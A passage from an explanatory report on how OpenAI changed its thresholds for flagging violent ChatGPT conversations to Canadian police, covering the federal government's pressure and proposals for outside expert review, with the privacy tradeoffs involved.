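In its letter of 26 February, OpenAI said that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that a conversation no longer has to mention a target, means and time before the company can report it. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned people who return, periodic reviews of the thresholds for flagging, and referrals to local support services for users in distress.

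It is harder to establish whether these promises have worked. In September Sharma said OpenAI had not taken meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families. OpenAI said in response to the province's lawsuit that it was continuing its safety work with governments and the police. It has since announced the limits on chats about violence described earlier.

Canada's federal government first put pressure on OpenAI by summoning its representatives to Ottawa. According to headlines in The Logic, it also reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes. In March the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have OpenAI review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The review could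 find other people who had fallen just short of the old threshold. Solomon said that OpenAI would apply its new standards to past cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

Lawmakers have also considered restricting access to chatbots. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that such restrictions do not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. It describes reported talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police.

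Outside experts would have no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, which would answer the plaintiffs' main complaint about how the company reached its decision. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only people who make money from these safety systems currently examine them. But the experts would see only the conversations that OpenAI chose to send them, so someone would have to check a sample of the cases it kept back. Each case would also show a private conversation to more strangers, and the person whose conversation it was would usually be someone who was never going to hurt anyone.
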